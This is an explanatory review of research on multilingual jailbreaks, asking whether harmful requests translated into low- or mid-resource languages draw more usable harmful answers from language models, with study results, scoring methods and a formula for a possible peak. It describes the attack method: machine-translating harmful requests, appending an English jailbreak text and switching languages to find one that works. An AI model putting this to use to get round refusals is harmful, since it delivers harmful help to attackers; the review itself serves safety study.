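# Do mid-resource languages draw the most usable harmful answers from language models?

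## What can happen when a harmful request is made in a less-represented language

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Before releasing a model, its developer usually trains it further to refuse requests for help with things such as violence, fraud and weapons. Models tend to refuse most reliably in English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 315 harmful requests to that year's ChatGPT and got unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of them in English and 28% in Bengali. Researchers call a request a jailbreak when its wording, or merely its translation into another language, gets the model to answer what it was trained to refuse.

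A model that has seen little text in a language tends to understand and write it less well, and a garbled answer is not much use to somebody who wants to do harm. Some researchers therefore infer that the risk should be greatest in languages the model handles competently but in which it still refuses harmful requests inconsistently, rather than in those it has seen least. Testing this idea requires careful definitions of "little data" and "harmful answer".

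### How much text a model has seen in each language

Many developers build their training sets from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Common Crawl lists Google's T5 models and the Falcon models among those trained on its data. The archive's pages are spread very unevenly across languages. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) lists each language's share of the crawl alongside its number of first- and second-language speakers. Some of its figures follow, with the language groups that most researchers use.

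| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,452 | 45.9% | high-resource |
| Italian | 68 | 2.57% | high-resource |
| Vietnamese | 85 | 1.03% | high-resource |
| Swedish | 13 | 0.70% | mid-resource |
| Thai | 60 | 0.41% | mid-resource |
| Hindi | 602 | 0.16% | mid-resource |
| Bengali | 272 | 0.093% | low-resource |
| Tamil | 86 | 0.045% | low-resource |
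| Swahili | 71 | 0.008% | low-resource |

*Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) points out that "low-resource" refers only to scarcity in the training data, so Tamil is low-resource and Italian is high-resource, even though Tamil has more speakers. Similarly, Swedish has more than four times Hindi's share of the training data, with about a fiftieth of the speakers.

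Part of the skew towards English comes from the web itself, though people disagree about how large that part is. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026. OBDILCI's *English@Web* calls W3Techs a biased source and estimates that around 20% of web pages are in English. The crawl probably adds its own skew. In *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, Ortiz Suarez (2024), writing for Common Crawl, acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English and asked speakers of other languages to submit website addresses for the crawler to start from.

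A language's *resource level* is the amount of text in that language in a model's training data. Developers seldom publish these amounts, so researchers estimate them from the language's share of a web crawl. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are mid-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Lai and colleagues put languages under 0.01% in a fourth tier, which Deng and colleagues merged into the low-resource group. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) still uses the three-way split, but some studies draw the lines elsewhere. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024), for example, extends the middle group down to 0.01%.

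Common Crawl's percentages are only a rough stand-in for the amount of text a model was trained on. They come from an automatic detector that records the main language of each web page, so a page with three sentences counts as much as a page with three thousand. The detectors also make mistakes, especially on many of the languages with little text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages, ran eight popular language detectors on it, and concluded that earlier tests had overstated the detectors' accuracy on web text for many languages. One reason is that many detectors were trained mainly on religious writing for their rarer languages. A share of 0.008% could therefore be off by a good deal. Even an accurate share doesn't show how much text a model was trained on. If a developer uses ten times as much text in the same proportions,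 the model is trained on ten times as much Bengali, but Bengali still counts as "low-resource" by the usual cut-offs.

### Why the refusals are mostly English

A model trained only to predict the next word will continue almost any text, harmful or not. *Safety training* is the later stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Usually, people write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank pairs of its own answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they preferred. For both steps, the developer needs many harmful requests paired with suitable responses, and most of the available examples are in English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that most of the methods depend on large annotated datasets that do not exist for most of the world's languages.

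The shortage has practical causes. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, note that native speakers willing to do this unpleasant work are costly and slow to recruit. Machine translation is cheaper, but it carries over English examples and misses what is specifically dangerous or hateful in another country. Having a language model write the missing data is also difficult, because a well-trained model often refuses to translate the harmful request. The separate filter models that some developers place around a chatbot share part of the problem because, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual filters draw much of their training data from machine-translated English.

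Pretraining, meanwhile, takes in every language on the web. Deng and colleagues trace the gap to this mismatch, in which a model learns Thai or Bengali during pretraining but safety training does little to govern how it uses them. Developers have largely relied on refusals learned in English carrying over to other languages, an assumption that *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes as underexplored. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports evidence of some carryover across four widely used models, but too little to make safety training in the other languages unnecessary.

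Translated safety data may not close the gap by itself. For *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated a standard set of human preferences into several languages and trained a model on it. Training in a high-resource language made the model less harmful and better at following instructions, but training in a low-resource language had little or no effect. This suggests that a model needs some grasp of a language before it can learn to refuse in it.

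### Refusals, useless answers and usable ones

A model may refuse a harmful request. It may instead give a useless answer because it misread the question, strayed off the subject or wrote incoherently. Or it may give a *usable harmful answer*, one that addresses the request and is coherent enough to act on. Useless answers are more likely when the model has a weak command of the language. *The Language Barrier* found that responses were less relevant in low-resource languages, where models follow instructions less well.

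A study that records only whether the model refused cannot tell a useless answer from a usable one. Suppose somebody puts the same 100 harmful requests to one model in two languages, A and B, with these (invented) results:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 60 |
| Irrelevant or incoherent answers | 6 | 32 |
| Usable harmful answers | 34 | 8 |

A person looking for help with a crime would get it more than four times as often in language A as in language B. The non-refusal rate doesn't capture this difference, because it is 40% in both languages.

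Deng and colleagues sorted answers into "unsafe" (harmful content, or a direct response to the harmful request), "safe" (a refusal, or an answer with nothing harmful in it) and "invalid" (unnatural or irrelevant). The share of ChatGPT's answers that were unsafe or invalid was similar in Thai, a mid-resource language (20.6%), and Javanese, a low-resource one (20.0%). But of the 315 answers in each language, 57 were unsafe in Thai and 27 in Javanese, where another 36 were invalid. This one pair of languages is not enough to generalise from, since in Bengali, which is also low-resource, unsafe answers outnumbered invalid ones by more than three to one.

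Many tests still use only two labels. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that multilingual benchmarks reduce safety to whether a model refuses, and that they can record a failure of basic grammar as a safety failure. Three labels are better but still coarse. An answer counts as "unsafe" for Deng and colleagues if it contains something harmful or responds directly to the request, but it need not be complete or correct enough to use. Some studies therefore grade how harmful an answer is instead of giving it a label.

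### The usual test

Most studies of the question start by translating a list of harmful English requests. For a pilot, Deng and colleagues ran 15 requests through Google Translate into 30 languages, ten from each resource group. For the main study, they had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages, and a second group of native speakers checked a sample. When they used machine translations instead, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate over the nine languages rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%. The failures therefore did not depend on skilled translation, and an attacker does not need to know the language.

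Next, the researchers send each translated request to the model and collect the answers. They usually set the model to pick the most likely next word every time, which reduces randomness. Few teams can read Javanese, Burmese and Swahili, so many translate the answers back into English (*back-translation*). A second language model, the *judge model*, then labels each English version using written definitions of the labels. In Deng and colleagues' pilot, human evaluators also labelled the answers. Their agreement with the judge, GPT-4, was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

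That is reassuring about the judge but less so about the back-translation, because the humans also read translated text. Deng and colleagues argue that one can tell safe answers from unsafe ones without a high-quality translation. This is plausible for telling a refusal from a set of instructions, but seems less so for telling a usable answer from a muddled one, because translation software can fix broken sentences or garble clear ones.

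Models used to judge answers also have biases. Aziz and colleagues, who worked with 23 languages, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only to decide whether an answer was a refusal. It agreed with human readers on 92.5% of 600 examples. Most of the disagreements were over answers that GPT-4o-mini labeled as refusals and the humans did not, so the study's refusal rates are probably a little high.

Studies usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that they count as answered. Neuwinger and colleagues count a request as answered if the judge finds that the model complied unsafely, while other studies count anything short of a refusal. The rate also depends on what the researchers do with the translated requests. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of Deng and colleagues' requests on average across the nine languages. The figure is 44.8% if a request counts as answered when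 ChatGPT gives an unsafe reply in *any* of the languages. When the researchers added a well-known English jailbreak text to each translated request, the average rose to 80.9%, with hardly any difference between high- and low-resource languages. All three figures come from the same model and the same 315 requests, so comparing success rates from different studies means little without knowing how each was calculated.

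The findings so far could support three views. The first is that harm rises steadily as training data decreases, as Deng and colleagues saw in the group averages for ChatGPT and GPT-4 when they translated the requests and added nothing. The second is that usable harm is greatest at middle levels of training data, where a model already writes competently but does not yet refuse as reliably, though the evidence for this mostly combines two trends that researchers measured separately. The third is that the ranking of languages by harm no longer follows the amount of training data. Among the open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested in 2026, Qwen3.5-27B had an average failure rate under 1% both in English and in translation, and Llama-3.3-70B failed more often in English than in translation.

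## The view that harm rises steadily as training data falls

If a model's refusals decline faster than its ability as training data gets scarcer, then the less training data a language has, the more usable harm the model should produce in it. The case for this view rests largely on two 2023 studies, which tested the same version of GPT-4 with different requests and translators and got similar results.

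### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it stayed on the subject and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it. They labelled an answer "unclear" if it was nonsense, misread the instruction, or explained the instruction's words without helping. Refusals included replies in which GPT-4 wrote that it did not understand the language.

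They grouped the languages by how much labelled and unlabelled text exists in each, rather than by share of a web crawl. As a result, they classed Hindi and Arabic as high-resource and Bengali as mid-resource, all one group higher than in Deng and colleagues' study.

| Language | Group | Success (%) | Refusal (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | low | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
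| Hmong | low | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | low | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | mid | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | mid | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hebrew | mid | 7.1 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| Ukrainian | mid | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| Hindi | high | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Arabic | high | 3.7 | 93.8 | 2.5 |
| Mandarin | high | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 |
| Italian | high | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| English (untranslated) | high | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

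The study's headline figure of 79% is the share of instructions for which at least one of the four low-resource languages got a harmful answer. The same calculation gives 22% for the mid-resource group and 11% for the high-resource one. Averaging the individual languages, excluding English, gives lower success rates of 35%, 8% and 3%, with the groups in the same order. The low-resource group also led on 15 of Yong and colleagues' 16 instruction topics and tied on the other. The English jailbreak text that Deng and colleagues also used succeeded on 56% of the instructions, slightly more than Zulu alone.

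Yong and colleagues found many of the translated answers coherent and on topic, and concluded that researchers had underestimated the model's command of low-resource languages. They also noticed that the English jailbreak text produced more detailed answers with more technical vocabulary. Their bar for success was low. One of the Zulu successes they print begins by explaining that a VPN lets people get around government censorship, which is widely known. The 53% for Zulu is therefore the share of answers that were at least slightly helpful, and the share that gave complete, workable instructions was presumably lower.

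### The MultiJail results

Deng and colleagues called their set of translated requests MultiJail. The next table shows the percentages of unsafe and invalid answers they got when they sent the requests with nothing added.

| Language | Group | ChatGPT unsafe | ChatGPT invalid | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | high | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
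| Italian | high | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.9 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | mid | 6.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Korean | mid | 9.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Thai | mid | 18.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | low | 28.3 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| Swahili | low | 7.9 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Javanese | low | 8.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.3 |

Excluding English, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in mid-resource ones and 14.9% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's averages were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Deng and colleagues concluded from these averages that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The rise was steeper in their 30-language pilot, from about 11% to 55%, but the pilot was small and deliberately limited to hard cases. When they reran the main test on ChatGPT three times with some randomness in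 its choice of words, the groups kept the same order.

Both studies tested GPT-4 in six of the same languages. Their rates are within two percentage points in English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic and Bengali, and differ by more only in Thai (10.4% for Yong and colleagues, 5.1% for Deng and colleagues). Since one team used machine translation and human labels and the other used human translation and a judge model, the differences between languages probably don't result from either method. Aziz and colleagues tested a wider range of languages and also found that refusals fell with resource level, averaging 87.9% in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven mid-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

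### Newer tests

GPT-4 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are now old models. In *LSR* (Linguistic Safety Robustness), Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages, and on English requests with the same aims. Gemini refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Yoruba has the most text online of the four languages, and Igala, with about two million speakers, has very little. The results fit a steady rise in harm as training data falls.

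These rates are estimates from 14 requests per language, so a single request changes a rate by about seven percentage points. Yoruba and Igala differ by about three requests, which could be chance. The difference of about eight requests between English and Igala is harder to attribute to chance, but the English prompts were direct, while those in the other languages presented the same requests as folklore, history or drama. Faruna argues that the language mattered more than the framing. That may be right, but the published rates don't separate the two effects.

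The paper's summary measure also has a slip in it. Faruna defines the loss of refusals in a language as

1 − (refusal rate in that language ÷ refusal rate in English).

For Igala, this gives 1 − 0.35/0.90, or about 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, which is 0.90 − 0.35. The order of the languages is the same either way.

The scoring is a bigger worry. Faruna's program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I can't" or had fewer than 20 words. It would have counted a longer refusal written in Igala as compliance, a weakness that Faruna acknowledges. Keyword scoring can be badly wrong on translated requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) covers 50 requests put to each of three models in low-resource languages. A keyword search counted 96% of the attacks as successful, a scoring model 63%, and a stricter scorer 3%. In 31 of its 50 answers, one of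 the models, Vicuna, had only translated the request back into English.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which used a judge model instead of keywords, provides some independent evidence about Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's safety score was 0.65 on English requests and 0.53 across four languages, including English, with the same number of requests in each. This implies an average of about 0.49 for the other three languages. The drop was the largest among the 14 models compared, and two of the strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had no drop.

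*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, and between five and eight in each of five other languages, including Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small judge model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Even if the labels are right, the counts for the five languages are too close to rank them. Like the Gemini results, these counts suggest that English is safer than other languages, but they are weaker evidence that harm keeps rising as training data falls.

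### Are the least-represented languages the worst?

Deng and colleagues' 2023 tables don't show a steady rise. For five of their translated languages, ordered from the largest share of Common Crawl to the smallest, ChatGPT's unsafe rates were 2.9% in Italian, 7.9% in Vietnamese, 18.1% in Thai, 28.3% in Bengali and 7.9% in Swahili. GPT-4's rates, in the same order, were 2.5%, 4.8%, 5.1%, 12.7% and 6.3%. Both models' rates rise as far as Bengali and then drop for Swahili, though Swahili has less than a tenth of Bengali's share.

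This does not show in the group averages, and ChatGPT's low-resource average depends heavily on Bengali. Without it, the average of Swahili and Javanese is 8.3%, which is below the mid-resource average of 11.3%. GPT-4's result does not depend on a single language. Its lowest unsafe rate in a low-resource language (6.3%, Swahili) was higher than its highest rate in any other language (5.1%, Thai). Yong and colleagues' results show the same separation, with attacks succeeding more often in Guarani, the least successful low-resource language, than in Bengali, the most successful of the rest. So for GPT-4 the low-resource group was the worst in both studies, but within that group less data did not reliably mean more harm.

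Models' poor ability in low-resource languages accounts for some of the exceptions. About two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, and often it just named the language or translated the instruction into English. Hmong had the lowest refusal rate, under 5%, but attacks in Zulu succeeded nearly twice as often. Javanese looks similar, since both ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave more invalid answers than unsafe ones.

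This explanation does not work for Swahili. Only 0.3% of ChatGPT's Swahili answers were invalid, so it rarely wrote gibberish, and 91.7% were safe, a higher share than in Korean. Some of the safe answers may have been harmless replies instead of refusals. Something other than the amount of Swahili on the web must have made a difference.

Swahili's rate is also easy to misquote. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) put the MultiJail requests to newer models in four low-resource languages and compared its results with the 83.49% harmful-answer rate that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili. They got that rate by adding the English jailbreak text to the requests. Translation alone gave 7.9%, so the apparent improvement since 2023 is mostly a difference in method. The newer study did find that every model it tested gave harmful answers least often in English.

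A steady rise also requires a model that refuses well in English and can still write its weakest languages. Fewer models did both in 2023 than the results for GPT-4 might suggest. Deng and colleagues put the same requests to Vicuna, which had no specific safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 57% of them in English, but only 29% on average in the low-resource languages, where 62% of its answers were invalid. Vicuna refused few requests even in English, so its unsafe rate fell in the low-resource languages because it handled them poorly. Llama2-chat, which had safety training, gave unsafe answers to an average of 2.2% of requests in the high-resource languages, 4.6% in the mid-resource ones and 1.7% in the low-resource ones, where a third of its answers were invalid.

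Small models can still give fewer harmful answers in lower-resource languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), the average rate of harmful answers from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the intent of 99% of the English requests, but only 10% to 48% of those in the other languages. The rate of harmful answers was about the same in English and the other languages for requests the models understood (68% and 71%, excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text), but fell from 64% to 54% for those they did not understand. The comprehension test used separate outputs, so this is a correlation, but it is consistent with misunderstanding reducing harm.

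At least one small model, however, is less safe in low-resource languages. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran the MultiJail requests on 13 models and found that Llama 3.1-8B's unsafe rate was 17.4 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The average gap across all 13 models was only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Attackers and ordinary speakers

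One can accept all these exceptions and still argue that an attacker needs only one language that works. GPT-4's poor Guarani doesn't stop an attacker who can try Zulu next. In 2023, Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two cents per 1,000 characters. An attacker can also translate the answers back and discard the useless ones, so a high rate of unclear answers does little more than slow the attacker down.

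An attacker who could choose among three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, would have got an unsafe answer from ChatGPT to 35% of the MultiJail requests, compared with 27% for the three mid-resource languages and 11% for the three high-resource ones. For GPT-4 the figures are 23%, 9% and 6%. All three groups allow the same number of attempts, so that doesn't explain the low-resource group's higher rates. These results are good evidence against the idea that poor ability makes low-resource languages safe. They are weaker evidence that harm rises steadily as training data falls, because the attacker needs only one language in a group to work, however the others perform.

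Most ordinary speakers, by contrast, will use their own language whether or not it is the most dangerous one. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, in their broad sense of the term. Even a speaker of Swahili, the safest of Deng and colleagues' low-resource languages, would have got unsafe answers to these requests from ChatGPT about 12 times as often as an English speaker. An answer too muddled to serve as instructions could still hurt someone who had asked about self-harm.

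But speakers of better-represented languages were also exposed, and ChatGPT had the same unsafe rate in Vietnamese, a high-resource language, as in Swahili. These rates also cover only harmful requests. Most of the MultiJail requests come from a collection that people wrote while deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, so the rates do not show how often a typical user would come across a harmful answer.

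### Where safety data should go

If harm is greatest where text is scarcest, a developer should spend less on additional English examples and add new safety data in the least-represented languages first. Deng and colleagues' results for SeaLLM-v2, which was given extra training in Southeast Asian languages, are encouraging. Its unsafe rates were 4.4% in Thai, 2.9% in Vietnamese and 6.0% in Javanese, lower than those of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in all three. In Bengali and Swahili, which the extra training did not cover, it gave unsafe answers to 26% and 30% of the requests, and most of the rest were invalid. The extra training included ordinary text as well as examples of good answers, though, so the safety data may not fully explain the low rates.

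Deng and colleagues also tried generating the data automatically. They had ChatGPT write 50 pairs of requests and answers in English, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and translate them into the nine other languages. After they trained ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs, its average unsafe rate over the nine languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. But as they raised the proportion of unsafe requests in the training pairs from none to all, the model's average score on two general tests of reasoning fell from 47% to 35%. They suspected that this was because the refusals in the training data were too curt. The method also relies on the model's own translations, which are likely to be worst in the languages where the data is most needed. *The Language Barrier* found little or no benefit from safety training in a low-resource language.

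Fixing the weakest languages would help their speakers straight away but would only partly stop attackers. If a developer had made ChatGPT perfectly safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, an attacker could still have switched between Arabic, Korean and Thai and got unsafe answers to 27% of the requests, down from 45% with all nine languages available. With GPT-4, the same fix would have reduced the share from 27% to 9% at best.

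The two aims can also conflict when a developer has to choose between languages. A developer trying to protect the most speakers would start with Bengali, which has well over a hundred times as many as Igala. But an attacker with a translation program can use Igala no matter how few people speak it, and if Gemini really refuses only a third of harmful requests in Igala, putting it off leaves attackers able to exploit it. Fixing this may not take thousands of human-written examples in every such language, since Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language were often enough to improve a classifier they had trained on high-resource languages.

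## The view that usable harm is greatest at middle levels of training data

As the amount of training data in a language falls, usable harm can keep rising only while the model can still write that language. If a model needs less text to write a language than to refuse reliably in it, usable harm should be low in English, low in the rarest languages and highest somewhere in between. This explanation is called the *capability–alignment crossover* in this report.

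### Where the idea comes from

Researchers have rarely stated outright that usable harm peaks at middle levels of training data. Most of the relevant studies report two separate trends. *The Language Barrier*, for example, found that GPT-4's answers in low-resource languages were more often harmful and less often relevant. Together, the trends produce a peak only if refusals weaken before ability does as training data decreases.

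The main reason to expect this is *mismatched generalization*, a weakness that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model picks up abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Their example, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A model that has learnt to read Base64 may answer a harmful request written in it, because the examples it learnt to refuse were in ordinary prose. A model that can't read Base64 doesn't have this weakness. The same may be true of Bengali if a model has read plenty of it but seen few refusals in it. However, we can't tell from this analogy how much text a model needs to learn to read a language or to refuse harmful requests in it, and the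 location of any peak depends on both amounts.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) seem to have published the closest statement of the claim, in an appendix to *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* They asked 59 small models (at most 5 billion parameters) 70 harmful questions in English and six other languages. They reported that attacks on models built to handle many languages had relatively high success rates in mid-resource languages, and attributed this to mismatched generalization. Attacks on models that officially support only English generally succeeded more often in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. They warned against treating the low rates in languages such as Swahili as evidence of safety, because these models probably fail to write coherently in them.

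There is evidence for both halves of the argument, but it comes from different models. To check whether a single family of models shows both, the table below averages the published success rates for the multilingual families. It omits Llama 3.2, whose eight official languages don't include Arabic or Korean.

| Model family | English (%) | Chinese and Italian (%) | Arabic and Korean (%) | Bengali and Swahili (%) |
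|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 18.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 17.9 | 29.6 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 mini | 17.1 | 18.2 | 23.2 | 2.9 |

Only Qwen2 and the Phi models have their highest attack success rates in the mid-resource pair, Arabic and Korean. Wang and colleagues cite both Gemma 3 and Qwen2 as examples of this pattern, but Gemma 3's average is higher in Chinese and Italian. Qwen2's peak is also small, with 38 successes in 280 attempts compared with 30 in the high-resource pair. The drop in Bengali and Swahili is much clearer and occurs in all six families. These results are good evidence that attacks on small models fail more often in low-resource languages, but weak evidence that they succeed most often in mid-resource ones.

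*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar drop in models that handle images as well as text. Text attacks typically succeeded more often in high-resource languages. They succeeded less often in several low-resource languages, but the models did not refuse more often there. The paper calls this "robustness-by-failure".

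### A formula for the peak

The crossover can be put into a short formula. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a language's percentage share of web text, so that x is 0 for a language with 1% of the text, −1 for 0.1% and −2 for 0.01%. Let C(x) be the chance that the model's answer is competent if it gives one, and A(x) the chance that it refuses. The chance of a usable harmful answer is then

H(x) = C(x) × (1 − A(x)).

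In Yong and colleagues' results, GPT-4 refused fewer requests in Hmong than in Zulu, but a smaller share of its replies in Hmong were successes. It failed to refuse 83% of the requests in Zulu, and 64% of those replies were successes. In Hmong, the figures were 95% and 30%.

To find where H peaks, one has to assume something about the shapes of C and A. A simple choice is the logistic function,

s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

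an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Suppose that competence and refusal both follow this curve as data increases:

C(x) = s(k(x − c)) and A(x) = s(k(x − a)).

Here c is the point at which half of the model's answers are competent, a is the point at which it refuses half of the harmful requests, and k sets how steeply both curves climb. If a is greater than c, reliable refusal takes more data than competence. An S-shaped curve for refusal is at least plausible, since *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that refusals dropped sharply between the second and third of four resource tiers.

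Because 1 − s(z) equals s(−z), the formula becomes

H(x) = s(k(x − c)) × s(k(a − x)).

The peak of H is also the peak of its logarithm, which is easier to differentiate. The slope of ln s(z) is 1 − s(z), so the slope of ln H(x) is

k × [(1 − C(x)) − A(x)].

This is zero where 1 − C(x) = A(x), in other words where an incompetent answer is exactly as likely as a refusal. With less data than that, incompetence is the bigger obstacle, and more data increases harm. With more data than that, refusal is the bigger obstacle, and more data reduces harm. So there is only one peak. Writing the condition out gives s(k(c − x)) = s(k(x − a)), hence c − x = x − a, and

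x = (a + c) / 2.

The peak lies halfway between the two midpoints. Both factors of H equal s(k(a − c)/2) there, so the height of the peak is

[s(k(a − c)/2)]².

For example, if k = 2, c = −3 and a = −1, the model answers competently half the time in a language with 0.001% of web text and refuses half of the harmful requests in a language with 0.1%. H peaks at x = −2, or 0.01% of web text, where it equals s(2)², or about 0.78. The last column of the next table gives H for a second invented model, in which competence and refusal have the same midpoint (a = c = −2).

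| Share of web text | Competent, C | Not refused, 1 − A | Usable harm, H | H if a = c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001% | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

### Why the height matters

The last column also has a peak, even though refusal does not lag behind competence. At that peak, the second model refuses half of the requests and fails at half of those it answers, so the share of requests that get usable answers is 0.25. Even when refusal extends to languages with less training data than competence does, there is a small peak, about 0.014 high with a = −3 and c = −1.

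So a hump in the results doesn't prove that refusal needs more data than competence. The height of the hump also matters, whether or not the curves are logistic. Suppose that refusal and competence are independent. If a model is at least as likely to refuse as to be competent at every level of data, then H can never exceed C × (1 − C), which is at most 25%. A usable-harm rate above 25% in any language therefore means that the model is more likely to be competent than to refuse in that language.

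The 53% success rate against GPT-4 in Zulu passes this test, though Yong and colleagues counted even slightly helpful answers as successes. Llama2-chat's results in Deng and colleagues' study fail it. The model's average unsafe rate was highest in the mid-resource languages, as the crossover predicts, but the peak of 4.6% is too low to suggest that refusal lagged behind. The result doesn't rule out a lag either, because the study could have missed the highest point of the curve by testing the wrong languages.

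A drop in usable harm in the languages with the least training text may also have another cause. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers less often in Swahili than in Bengali, which seems to fit a peak at middle levels of training data. But almost none of its Swahili answers were invalid, so a rise in invalid answers probably doesn't explain the lower rate.

### Where the peak would be

If a study leaves out the languages with so little training text that harm falls again, it will find that harm rises steadily as text gets scarcer. In the first worked example, a researcher who tested languages with 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of web text would see harm climb from 2% to 78% and might reasonably conclude that it keeps climbing. Adding a language with 0.0001% would change that conclusion. The first two views are therefore compatible over part of the range and differ only about the languages with the least text.

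A model that refuses almost nothing gives the opposite result. A(x) is close to zero everywhere, so H roughly equals C and harm falls steadily with competence. This fits Deng and colleagues' results for Vicuna and Wang and colleagues' results for TinyLlama, an English-only model. Version 1.0 of TinyLlama's chat model gave harmful answers to 71% of the questions in English, 54% in Italian, 30% in Korean, 6% in Swahili and none in Bengali.

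"Middle levels of training data" is also imprecise. The peak in the worked example is at 0.01% of web text, which most researchers would class as low-resource. Real peaks may well be in that range too. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused most harmful requests in mid-resource languages but fewer than half in low-resource ones, so their average refusal rate probably falls to 50% somewhere below 0.1% of web text. If competence persists at lower shares than refusal does, as the crossover requires, the peak in the logistic model is at a still lower share. One of the three, Gemma-2-9B, refused 70% even in low-resource languages, so its refusal rate must reach 50% at a lower share than the average does.

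On this reading, usable harm could be greatest in the middle of the full range, from English down to languages with almost no text online, even if the low-resource group had a higher average than the mid-resource group. A comparison of the three usual groups would then show a steady rise and miss the peak within the low-resource group. The claim that mid-resource languages are the most dangerous is narrower than the claim that there is a crossover, and has less evidence behind it.

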